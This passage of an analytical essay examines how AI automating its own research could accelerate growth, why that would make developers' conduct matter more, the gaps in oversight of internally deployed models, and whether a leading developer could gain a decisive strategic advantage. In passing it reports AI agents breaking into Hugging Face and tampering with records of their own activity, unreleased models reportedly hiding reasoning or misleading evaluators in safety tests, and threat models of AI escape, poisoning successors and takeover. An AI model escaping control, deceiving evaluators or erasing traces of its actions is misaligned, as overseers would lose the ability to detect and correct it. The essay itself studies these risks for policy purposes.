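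*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why replacing workers could speed up growth so much. A firm that doubles its machines but keeps the same workforce usually less than doubles its output. If it could also buy AI workers, doubling both would double output. An economy that did this would also double its research workforce, which would improve technology, so output would more than double. The paper calls this argument relatively strong because the same growth models also account for steady modern growth and for growth under ancient conditions. It also notes that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to find.

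### Two weak loops

Automation can speed up economic growth without creating one very strong feedback loop, because several weak loops can reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network of technologies, in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research in all of them.

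The principle works with just two technologies, such as AI software and chips. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either one raises its own rate of improvement by 0.6 per cent and the other's by 0.5 per cent. If only software improves, each doubling takes longer than the last, because 0.6 is below 1. If both improve by 1 per cent, each rate rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent. Because this is above 1, each joint doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. Starting from a doubling time of 12 months, the equation reaches infinity in about 15 years. With cross-effects of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the total is 0.9, and each joint doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last.

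The two technologies can differ in strength. When each loop is below 1 by itself, the technologies accelerate together if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two loops' shortfalls from 1. Here, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 exceeds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues use the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops.

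In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. This finding depends heavily on that condition, and there is little evidence on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

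### Paying for more chips

Money creates a similar loop. In the version Cunningham and colleagues describe, better AI raises income, which pays for the chips and data that improve AI further. Income can mean a country's output or a single developer's revenue, and the difference is very large in practice.

Their formula again adds up the strengths of the loops and compares the total with 1. The software loop contributes about 0.6, which is the estimated 9 per cent productivity gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index divided by the 15 per cent threshold. The loop through training chips contributes 6.5 times the proportional rise in income per point. Developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of this growth, and models improved by 15 points a year, each point would raise revenue by about 7 per cent. The chip loop would then contribute almost 0.5,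 bringing the total just above 1.

The result is very different for national output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. Divided by 45 points, that is less than 0.02 per cent per point, and the loop contributes about a thousandth.

The revenue calculation is generous in several ways. The 9 per cent figure is probably too high, some of the revenue growth would have come without better models, and developers pay for most of their chips with investors' money rather than revenue. Although one developer can buy more chips without raising the price much, all of them can't do so at once. Still, the comparison shows that larger developer budgets could speed up AI progress a lot while the effect of that progress on national output was too small to measure.

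Local politics can weaken this loop. Opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even small obstacles to selling AI would slow revenue growth and therefore growth in chips.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even an accelerating software loop might improve only the narrow capabilities that AI research needs, not the broad ones that raise output in the rest of the economy. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. Suppose the software loops have a combined strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes later gains 0.3 per cent less useful for broad capabilities, perhaps because those capabilities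 require data that better algorithms can't supply. The figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and their progress slows down.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, games and much of software, where computers can check results quickly. Computational chemistry might produce designs for new materials while messier fields progressed slowly. They also accept that this division between narrow and broad acceleration is too clean. A system built only to score well on narrow tests might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples, which could soon improve broad skills too.

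This possibility makes benchmark scores weak evidence about future growth. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, so even if the estimate of a doubled pace is right, it mostly describes progress on narrow tasks.

### Why adoption could be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades, even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and changing how people and organisations work. There are separate limits on how fast the last step can happen. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise production. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to change even more slowly.

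Recent figures on AI use fit this account. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports estimates that usage rose from about 30 per cent at the end of 2024 to 36 per cent a year later, but that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults use AI every day. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If people got a quarter more done in those hours, total output would see a one-time rise of about 1.4 per cent. In the survey of executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

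American productivity has nevertheless been rising. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.9 per cent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from the asset manager GSFM. Some economists attribute part of the rise to AI. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), infers that AI is making a large contribution from the fact that output in information and communication technology rose while employment there fell.

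CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a simpler explanation. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output growth barely changed. AI could have that effect, but so could firms shedding surplus hours after a downturn. Growth in capital input also fell, which would be surprising if firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale. GSFM adds that building data centres raises output while employing few people, so spending on AI can raise measured productivity before AI makes anyone else more productive. Brown's evidence is more specific, but it comes from the sector where AI should help first and is only weak evidence about other industries.

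Economists disagree just as sharply about the future. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say the profession is far from a consensus on how AI will affect growth. Two leading researchers, Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones, for example, have starkly different views.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their historical examples are mostly tools for human workers, whereas sufficiently capable AI would replace the workers. Nordhaus makes this point with aircraft. Reducing the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but a drone needs no pilot on board, so the supply of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. A company that ran mostly on AI would have no old routines to change, and it could compete with existing firms instead of waiting for them to reorganise. Copying a trained AI worker also takes far less time than training a person.

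This reply is strong for software, research and other work that people do entirely on computers. It is weaker for work that requires building a factory, running a clinical trial or getting a licence, because an AI company would face the same delays. The reply also assumes that AI will be reliable enough to work without people. Today's usage figures neither support this assumption nor rule it out, because most current use is for separate tasks within human jobs.

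## Why faster progress would make developers' conduct matter more

The argument that acceleration would make developers' conduct matter more has three premises:

1. Acceleration raises the stakes, meaning the difference between a good outcome and a bad one.
2. It increases developers' influence, meaning the share of that difference that depends on their choices.
3. It lowers the chance of correction, meaning the chance that other people repair developers' mistakes before the harm becomes permanent.

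Conduct here includes what developers build, how carefully they test it, whom they let use it and what they tell the public. A simple way to combine the three factors is

importance = stakes × influence × (1 − chance of correction).

Suppose that the stakes are 100, that developers' choices settle 20% of them, and that other people would correct 80% of developers' mistakes, leaving 20% uncorrected. The importance of developers' conduct is then 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. If acceleration raises developers' influence to 30% and lowers the chance of correction to 40%, the importance rises to 100 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 18, even though the stakes haven't changed. But if their influence instead falls to 5%, the importance drops to 3. Faster progress can therefore make developers' conduct matter more even if one factor doesn't rise, but not if one falls far enough. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody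 has measured any of the three factors.

"Developers" can mean the whole group or any one of them. The group's importance is how much the outcome would change if all developers behaved differently, and a single developer's importance is how much it would change if only that developer did. If ten companies skip a safety test, persuading all ten to run it might prevent a disaster, but persuading only one would leave nine that might cause it. The premises are about the group, and acceleration could make the group far more important while each member remained easy to replace.

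### Eighteen months for a new rule

Correcting a mistake takes time, because someone has to notice it, decide what to do and get the power to do it. If AI progress were twice as fast as it is today, then in the 18 months a government might need to make a rule, AI would advance by what now takes three years. If progress were ten times as fast, AI would advance by what now takes 15 years.

Other responses are quicker. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and submit quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. The table shows how much progress would happen during each response, measured by how long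 that progress would take at today's pace.

| Response | Today's pace | Double pace | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule (18 months) | 1.5 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| Yearly review | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| Quarterly summary | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Incident report (72 hours) | 3 days | 6 days | 30 days |

Faster progress would undermine slow procedures the most. If progress were ten times faster than today, a report that arrives within 72 hours would still be useful, but a yearly review would mostly describe systems the developer had long since replaced.

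The table assumes a constant pace, but in an explosion the pace would keep rising. A government might start work on its rule the day AI takes over all the research. If progress then became ten times faster within 17 months, as in the earlier calculation, the first nine months would bring about 11 months' worth of progress, which would hardly look alarming. The next nine would bring more than three years' worth. A government that waited for clear signs of acceleration would start much too late.

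Faster progress can also remove the warnings themselves. Ord points out that larger jumps between releases would leave society no opportunity to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. For example, a flaw might become noticeable in models at level 3 on some capability scale and dangerous at level 5. If each release gains one level, people see the flaw in two releases before it becomes dangerous. If releases jump from level 2 to level 6, people first see the flaw when it is already dangerous.

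But governments can prepare for faster progress. Chan and colleagues recommend that they develop measures in advance, activate them as evidence comes in, and use AI to speed up their own work. Some rules also stay relevant longer than others. A list of forbidden capabilities can go out of date within months, while a duty to report incidents still applies to future models. The premise about correction is therefore strong for rules that lawmakers write after a problem appears, but weaker for powers that governments already hold.

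### Internal deployment

Outsiders can correct only the mistakes they know about, and they know least about the newest systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system can differ a lot from the version customers eventually get. Developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which try to comply with any request. They may also let a system read private code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's computers.

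When a developer releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. None of this happens when a company uses a model only internally, so outsiders learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit detailed trial plans to regulators before testing a drug.

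The delay can be long even when a company cooperates with outside evaluators. METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold became public only in November, almost four months later, and much of METR's evidence remains redacted. If progress were ten times as fast as today, the same delay would cover progress that now takes three years.

A fixed delay before release also leaves the public more generations behind if each generation of AI takes less time to build. If a developer uses every model internally for four months before releasing it and finishes a new one every six months, the public is never more than one generation behind. If it finishes one every month, the public is about four behind. By the time outsiders find a flaw in a model, that model may have helped to build the next three or four. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment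 as "upstream" of what the public gets because a company's decisions about its own use of AI determine which systems exist later.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the gap between companies' internal and public models to widen. They argue that companies may release less as their systems improve, to keep the advantage for themselves, and that some of the most capable systems may never leave the company. But developers need revenue and investors, and a model that never reaches customers earns nothing directly, which is a reason to expect the opposite. There is already a gap, but its size is hard to establish. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a late 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Some of these models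 reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations in safety tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Existing laws only partly cover AI systems that companies use internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the European Union's AI Act may apply to models they never release. Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way, though it exempts systems that serve only scientific research. California's and New York's laws explicitly include internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify what companies report. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would allow enforcement only once a developer releases a system externally. Kwon and Casper add that companies can change internal systems continuously, so there may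 be no release date on which to reassess them.

All of this already gives developers considerable influence. Faster progress would add to it because more of the important decisions would fall between one outside check and the next. Their influence would grow more if the progress came from software running on existing chips, because they would then need far less outside cooperation. New chip factories and power stations would require suppliers, investors and local authorities, any of whom could refuse.

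### Three dangers, and doubts about them

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks of advanced AI. Dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than society can respond, people could lose control of AI systems, and the checks that keep any one actor from gaining too much power could weaken.

Defences that depend on physical work are slower than the dangers they address. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. The order of discoveries also matters, because even a short gap could be disastrous if models can help design pathogens before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

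People could lose control as they take less part in the research, because they would have fewer chances to notice problems and would gradually lose the expertise needed to fix them. A misaligned system, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could "poison" the development of its successors, making them misaligned too. It could also escape from the computers where its developers meant to keep it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this, since they also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Chan and colleagues consider human extinction possible in the extreme case. They add that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

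Checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. Someone with secret access to a far better model could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Automation could also weaken the check that officials and soldiers provide. Governments today depend on large numbers of them, and they can refuse to cooperate in an abuse of power. A government that had automated their work would need fewer people to cooperate.

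Chan and colleagues also give reasons why these dangers might not materialise. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society time to respond. Generally superhuman systems might still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and official approval. AI could speed up safety research, and the spread of capabilities to many actors could help preserve checks on power. In fields where defence has the advantage, better AI might even make the world more stable.

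Acceleration may bring the stakes forward without raising them. If very powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2045, people may face much the same dangers 15 years earlier. They would also get the benefits 15 years earlier, including cures for people who would otherwise have died. Acceleration adds to the total stakes only where speed itself causes harm, such as when a vaccine comes too late or frightened rivals attack before they have had time to negotiate. The premise that acceleration raises the stakes is therefore less secure than the premise about correction. But even if the total stakes stay the same, one month of decisions at ten times the current pace would affect as much progress as ten months of decisions do now.

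### Speed without monopoly, monopoly without speed

Acceleration's contribution is easier to see when separated from the number of developers and from AI's effects on the rest of the world.

| Case | Stakes | Developers' influence | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, twelve equal developers | High | High for the group, low for each one | Low |
| Slow progress, one monopolist | Possibly just as high in the long run | High, all in one company | Higher, if governments act |
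| Fast progress in AI research only | Lower at first | High over what AI becomes | High at first, then falling |

With twelve equal developers, fast progress mainly makes it harder for outsiders to correct what developers do. Outsiders can't keep up with any of them, so the outcome depends heavily on how the group behaves. But if one company stopped its research, that would remove only a twelfth of the effort, and the other eleven would soon reach the same results. An agreement among all twelve could therefore change far more than one company acting alone.

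The monopolist's conduct matters a great deal even without any acceleration, because customers have no alternative and everyone depends on one company's decisions. But slower progress leaves more time to respond. A legislature could spend two years on an inquiry and two more on a law, and the systems it was regulating would still be recognisable. The monopolist might use those years to lobby against the law, so the extra time makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it.

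A calm economy is poor evidence that developers' decisions can wait. If only AI research accelerates, factories, hospitals and most offices may carry on as before. The immediate stakes are lower, though not negligible, since a system that is good at software may also be good at breaking into computers. Governments have time to prepare, but little visible reason to do so. If that research then produces a method that lets models learn many other skills quickly, the stakes rise and the time left to prepare shrinks.

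### Objections

If AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which it could, the stakes might not rise. Ord thinks it would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction, because reducing them also requires deliberation within companies and understanding in society. Even equal help can have unequal effects. Suppose a virus takes 12 months of computer work to create, while a vaccine takes six months of computer work and six of manufacturing. At today's speed, both are ready after a year. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the virus is ready after about five weeks and the vaccine after about six and a half months. Defenders have a better chance of keeping pace in cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly on computers, although organisations can still be slow to install fixes.

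Someone also has to assign AI systems to safety research. A developer with the equivalent of a million AI researchers could put half of them on safety, or almost none. If safety research can accelerate that much, the stakes may fall, but developers' influence rises because this allocation becomes one of the most important decisions anyone makes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption leads to a different objection. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, its effects depend largely on the hospitals, banks and government departments that decide where to use it and how to check its work. Developers' conduct would then matter less. The objection is convincing for harms that occur when organisations use AI, such as medical errors, unfair loan decisions or badly managed job losses. It doesn't apply to harms from internal deployment, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which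 involved no customers. Slow adoption also leaves most organisations without the newest AI for longer, including those that would need it to defend themselves.

Developers might also lose influence to their own systems. As AI takes over the research, a company's staff may end up approving plans they no longer understand, and if they lost control completely, their later conduct would make no difference. But people would still have decided earlier what goals to train into the systems, what permissions to give them, and what evidence to demand before handing over more of the work. A company that runs thousands of experiments a day can't review each one, but it can decide in advance that no system may alter its own monitoring software. Developers' influence would therefore be greatest shortly before the handover and might fall steeply afterwards. This is a reason to pay attention to their conduct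 early, before anyone can be sure that an intelligence explosion is coming.

Slow progress is not necessarily safe either. Gradual harm can be harder to resist, because people come to depend on a company or technology in steps too small to provoke a reaction. And if each year of slow progress carries a 2 per cent risk of a permanent mistake, the risk over 20 years is about 33 per cent, which is more than if a single year of explosive progress carried a 20 per cent risk. But that explosive year would still carry ten times as much risk as any of the slow ones, so acceleration can make each decision more important without making the whole transition more dangerous.

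### Acting on an uncertain explosion

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that Chan and colleagues worry about such an explosion but regard it as far from certain, and expect little time for adjustments if it occurs. Whether precautions are worthwhile depends on their drawbacks and on how much harm they would prevent, whether or not an explosion happens.

Consider a reporting requirement that costs society 5 units. It prevents harm worth 4 units if progress stays steady and 40 if there is an explosion. If the probability of an explosion is 10 per cent, the expected benefit is

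0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6,

so the requirement is worth its cost. It remains so at any probability above about 3 per cent. Now compare a ban on using AI in AI research, which costs 30 units, prevents harm worth 100 in an explosion and achieves nothing otherwise. It is worthwhile only if the probability is above 30 per cent. A doubtful explosion can therefore justify cheap precautions long before it justifies drastic ones.

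This kind of calculation is easy to abuse. If someone claims that the reporting requirement would prevent harm worth 4,000 units in an explosion, the requirement is justified even if the probability of an explosion is 0.03 per cent, and the result depends entirely on a guess about the size of the catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the precaution works, but a rule that takes effect 15 years' worth of progress too late may prevent nothing, however large the harm.

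Thorstad uses windfall clauses, under which technology companies commit to sharing profits above a certain level, to show what his scepticism implies for policy. He writes that these clauses would deserve "herculean efforts" today if the singularity hypothesis were true. Because he considers it improbable, he thinks they are still important but less urgent. He makes a similar point about catastrophic risks. If AI develops more slowly, rivals have more time to compete with the leading project, and humanity has more time to learn and react. Later generations may also know more about the problem, and safety methods designed for today's systems may not suit future ones.

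Thorstad therefore disputes that an explosion is likely, but largely accepts that one would make early action more important. His case for waiting is reasonable for expensive measures against remote dangers, but weaker for measures that would show whether the danger is remote. People who plan to respond later have to know when to start, and internal deployment makes that hard to tell. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish would be just as useful to a sceptic, because they could show that progress was running into diminishing returns.

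Some proposals would limit the speed of progress directly. Chan and colleagues suggest capping how fast capabilities can grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. With a wait of 90 days, a developer could start using new models in its research at most about four times a year. By Ord's reasoning, this would rule out a mathematical singularity, though each generation could still bring a very large improvement.

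Such a wait would slow a developer substantially only if AI was greatly accelerating its research. If the newest model makes research 10 per cent faster than the previous one did, a developer that waits 90 days before using it loses about nine days' work. If the model doubles the pace, the developer loses 90 days' work.

Patel wants developers to release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Outsiders could then find flaws before later models inherited them. But some models may be too dangerous to release, and under Patel's rule a developer couldn't use such a model to build its successor either. That would be a sensible precaution, but it would also give the developer a strong reason to declare the model safe. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse its power over the pace of research by slowing down every company except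 a favoured one.

Other measures would be useful at any speed of progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would protect whistleblowers and require regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to report imminent dangers within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could halt a model only through a federal judge, and only to prevent near-term harm that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects. The high threshold for halting a model makes that power a last resort, so most of the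 bill's practical value would come from the reviews and reports. They could catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened without any intelligence explosion.

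## Whether the leading developer pulls further ahead

Accelerating progress can widen the capability gap between the leading developer and its rivals even if the leader's head start, measured in time, does not grow. That head start is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's present level, and the capability gap depends on how much progress developers make in that time.

### Two developers, four months apart

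Suppose two developers have automated their research, own equal numbers of chips and follow the same path four months apart. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always 2^(4/4.5), or about 1.85, times as efficient as the follower's.

Now let both follow the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculated, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The equation reaches infinity at month 19 for the leader and at month 23 for the follower. At month t, the ratio between them is

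((23 − t) / (19 − t))^2.56,

where 2.56 is 1/(λ − β).

| Month | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 13 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 54 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 31 | 62 |

The ratio starts below 1.85 because doublings on this path took longer than 4.5 months before month 0. The follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader. Ord expects recursive self-improvement in general to widen the capability gap to a rival a few months behind in the same way, which would make it more likely that the winner takes all.

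The bottom row is the least reliable, because the model must break down at some point before month 19. If software hits a ceiling after a hundredfold improvement, the leader reaches it just before month 16, when it is about eight times as efficient as the follower. The follower reaches the same ceiling four months later, and the two are then equally efficient. In that case the leader's advantage is large but brief, and its importance depends on what the leader can do in those months.

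Slow feedback also shrinks the gap. If the pace of research changes only every six months, when a new model takes over, the ratio stays below 2 for the first 18 months. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that r is 0.9, the ratio falls from 2.0 at the start to 1.6 after 18 months. A fixed delay therefore becomes a growing gap only if progress accelerates.

A ratio of 62 would mean that the leader could run 62 times as many AI workers as a rival on the same chips, not that it would be 62 times as powerful. A rival with four times as many chips would have at least as much AI labour as the leader until about month 13, and the extra labour would also speed up the rival's research. The ratio also does not measure how much money, or how many votes or weapons, a developer could gain from this labour.

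### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme possibility is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He argues in *Superintelligence* that the speed of the takeoff largely determines whether one project gets this advantage. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will take off at the same time and none will be far enough ahead.

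His evidence is the typical lag between rivals in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States put a person in space about a month after the Soviet Union. For missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the lag was about 60 months. Such lags are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

Bostrom imagines a medium-length takeoff that takes a year, with the leading project six months ahead. After nine months, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and it reaches superintelligence three months later. The leader therefore finishes when its rival is only six months in, three months before the rival's AI does most of its own improvement. The leader can then make its lead permanent by disabling the rival project. If it does nothing, the rival has a superintelligence six months later.

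Rivals usually catch up by imitation, but Bostrom doubts that this gets easier as the gap widens. A follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's methods because they depend on technology it doesn't have. A sufficiently advanced leader could also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI workforce has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe, provided the AI systems share the project's goals.

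A developer with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The US government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, but Stalin rejected the proposal. Bostrom thinks that human organisations hold back partly because they dislike large gambles and can't foresee how a takeover would end. He warns that a superintelligent AI might have neither reason to hold back.

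### Can a slow takeoff do the same?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could gain such an advantage even if progress is gradual and spread across many companies, a situation in which Bostrom's argument seems to leave little to fear. Several times in the past three centuries, he argued, the strongest country of its day could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years should give as much advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in this kind of takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

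The leader could pull further ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it could use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, while each rival had only the public discoveries and fewer secret ones of its own. Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but a company has to keep far fewer secrets than a whole economy, and for months instead of decades.

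He later withdrew an important part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, the leader is three years ahead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, those 300 give the leader less than four months, and it needs 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

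He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the interval stays at three seconds, as in the table above. However, the interval shrinks if most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which corresponds to public research. A leader that makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses gets most of its progress from sources that also help its rivals.

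His conclusion may still hold after the correction, because a shorter lead in time may be enough when progress is faster. A reader suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that this could be a better model. On that view, 300 secret discoveries give about the same advantage at any speed, and acceleration helps the leader only if it increases the number of discoveries the leader keeps secret. That number will grow quickly if much of the research happens inside one company. The review suggests that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

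In a guest contribution to a reading guide, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), Christiano argued that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. One reader replied that the group need not outproduce the world, since overpowering its armies could be enough. Christiano answered that a thousandfold jump would still leave the group smaller than the world's militaries, and that a government would probably confiscate the assets of a firm that became so dominant.

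The 10,000-fold figure depends on the developer's budget. A developer that spends 50 billion dollars a year would need only a 200-fold jump to reach the same total. That is still a large jump, and doubling software efficiency doesn't double what a company can produce in the physical world. But Christiano's objection has weakened as budgets have grown. According to the review, he accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery".

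### Factories, permission and rivals

When the leader needs to build something physical, its enormous advantage in software may become a small advantage in time again. If a new weapon requires 24 months of factory construction, a leader that completes the design in month 18 has the weapon in month 42, and a follower that completes the same design in month 22 has it in month 46. Being the only one with the weapon for four months could be decisive, but the rival has had two years to see the factory going up and prepare. Both also need electricity, materials and official permission.

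Operations that run entirely on computers don't have this delay. If the leader finds a way to disable a rival's networks in month 18, it can act the same day, but the follower won't have a matching defence for another four months. Chan and colleagues therefore cite cyberspace as one area where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

They add that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. On the accelerating path in the table above, the leading developer has about three times its rival's software efficiency at month 12 and 62 times at month 18. A rival that believed in this path would have a strong reason to act early, and might do so even if the model was wrong and no such gap was coming.

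Rivals can also pool their research. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than a trade embargo, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. That argument would weaken as AI took over their work. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. Here he concedes quite a lot, since many governments or companies holding power jointly would be very different from one company holding it alone.

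### How quickly rivals catch up

Public evidence shows rivals staying close to the leader. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a capability that only one company sells may soon be available to anyone with enough chips to run it. The lead among closed models has also moved between companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from OpenAI in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held it in September 2026.

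Rivals can use a leading developer's released model to help train their own. They send it many questions and train on the answers, a method known as distillation. This is cheaper than discovering independently how to produce such answers. Distillation copies skills that show up in the answers, but not the leader's training methods or experimental records, so a company that relies on it tends to stay behind.

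Researchers take their employer's methods with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their company became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Automation could slow this spread of knowledge, because a laboratory where AI does most of the research has fewer employees who understand how its newest models work. But each of those employees' knowledge would be more valuable, so rivals would presumably offer more to hire them.

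Theft could quickly eliminate a lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only suitable chips to run it. In the example above, a follower that stole the leader's model in month 15 would immediately gain nearly sixfold in efficiency. Other stolen knowledge is usually less complete. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project, but it still needed four years after the first American bomb to build its own, partly because it had to make the materials.

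A developer can also lose a secret without a leak, when someone else makes the same discovery. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, but academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions like these may be closer to AI than bombs are, since, like AI, they don't require new physical infrastructure. He also points out that merely showing something is possible encourages others to attempt it.

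### What the four months leave out

The four-month lag applies to publicly available models. If the leading company uses a new model internally for another four months before releasing it, open models are eight months behind that model. With efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, the efficiency ratio rises from 1.85 to about 3.4. Outsiders also can't distill the model during that time, because they can't query it.

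The estimate also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it can't show whether faster research there has since widened the gap. METR's figures don't settle this either, because part of the acceleration may have been Anthropic catching up after a slow period.

Unequal compute is a more lasting advantage than a head start. Two developers might automate their research on the same day with equally good software, but one might have twice as many chips. If progress is proportional to research labour (λ = 1), the developer with more chips goes through every stage in half the time. After 17 months it reaches a point that its rival will reach only after 34, so it is 17 months ahead. If the two had equal compute but started four months apart, the lead would stay at four months.

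Bostrom expects computing power to rise roughly in proportion to funding in the short term. More funding can help a follower as easily as a leader. A large company or a government that starts late could overtake a small pioneer by buying more chips, as long as enough are for sale. If manufacturers can't meet demand, the chips that developers already own and long-term contracts with suppliers matter more.

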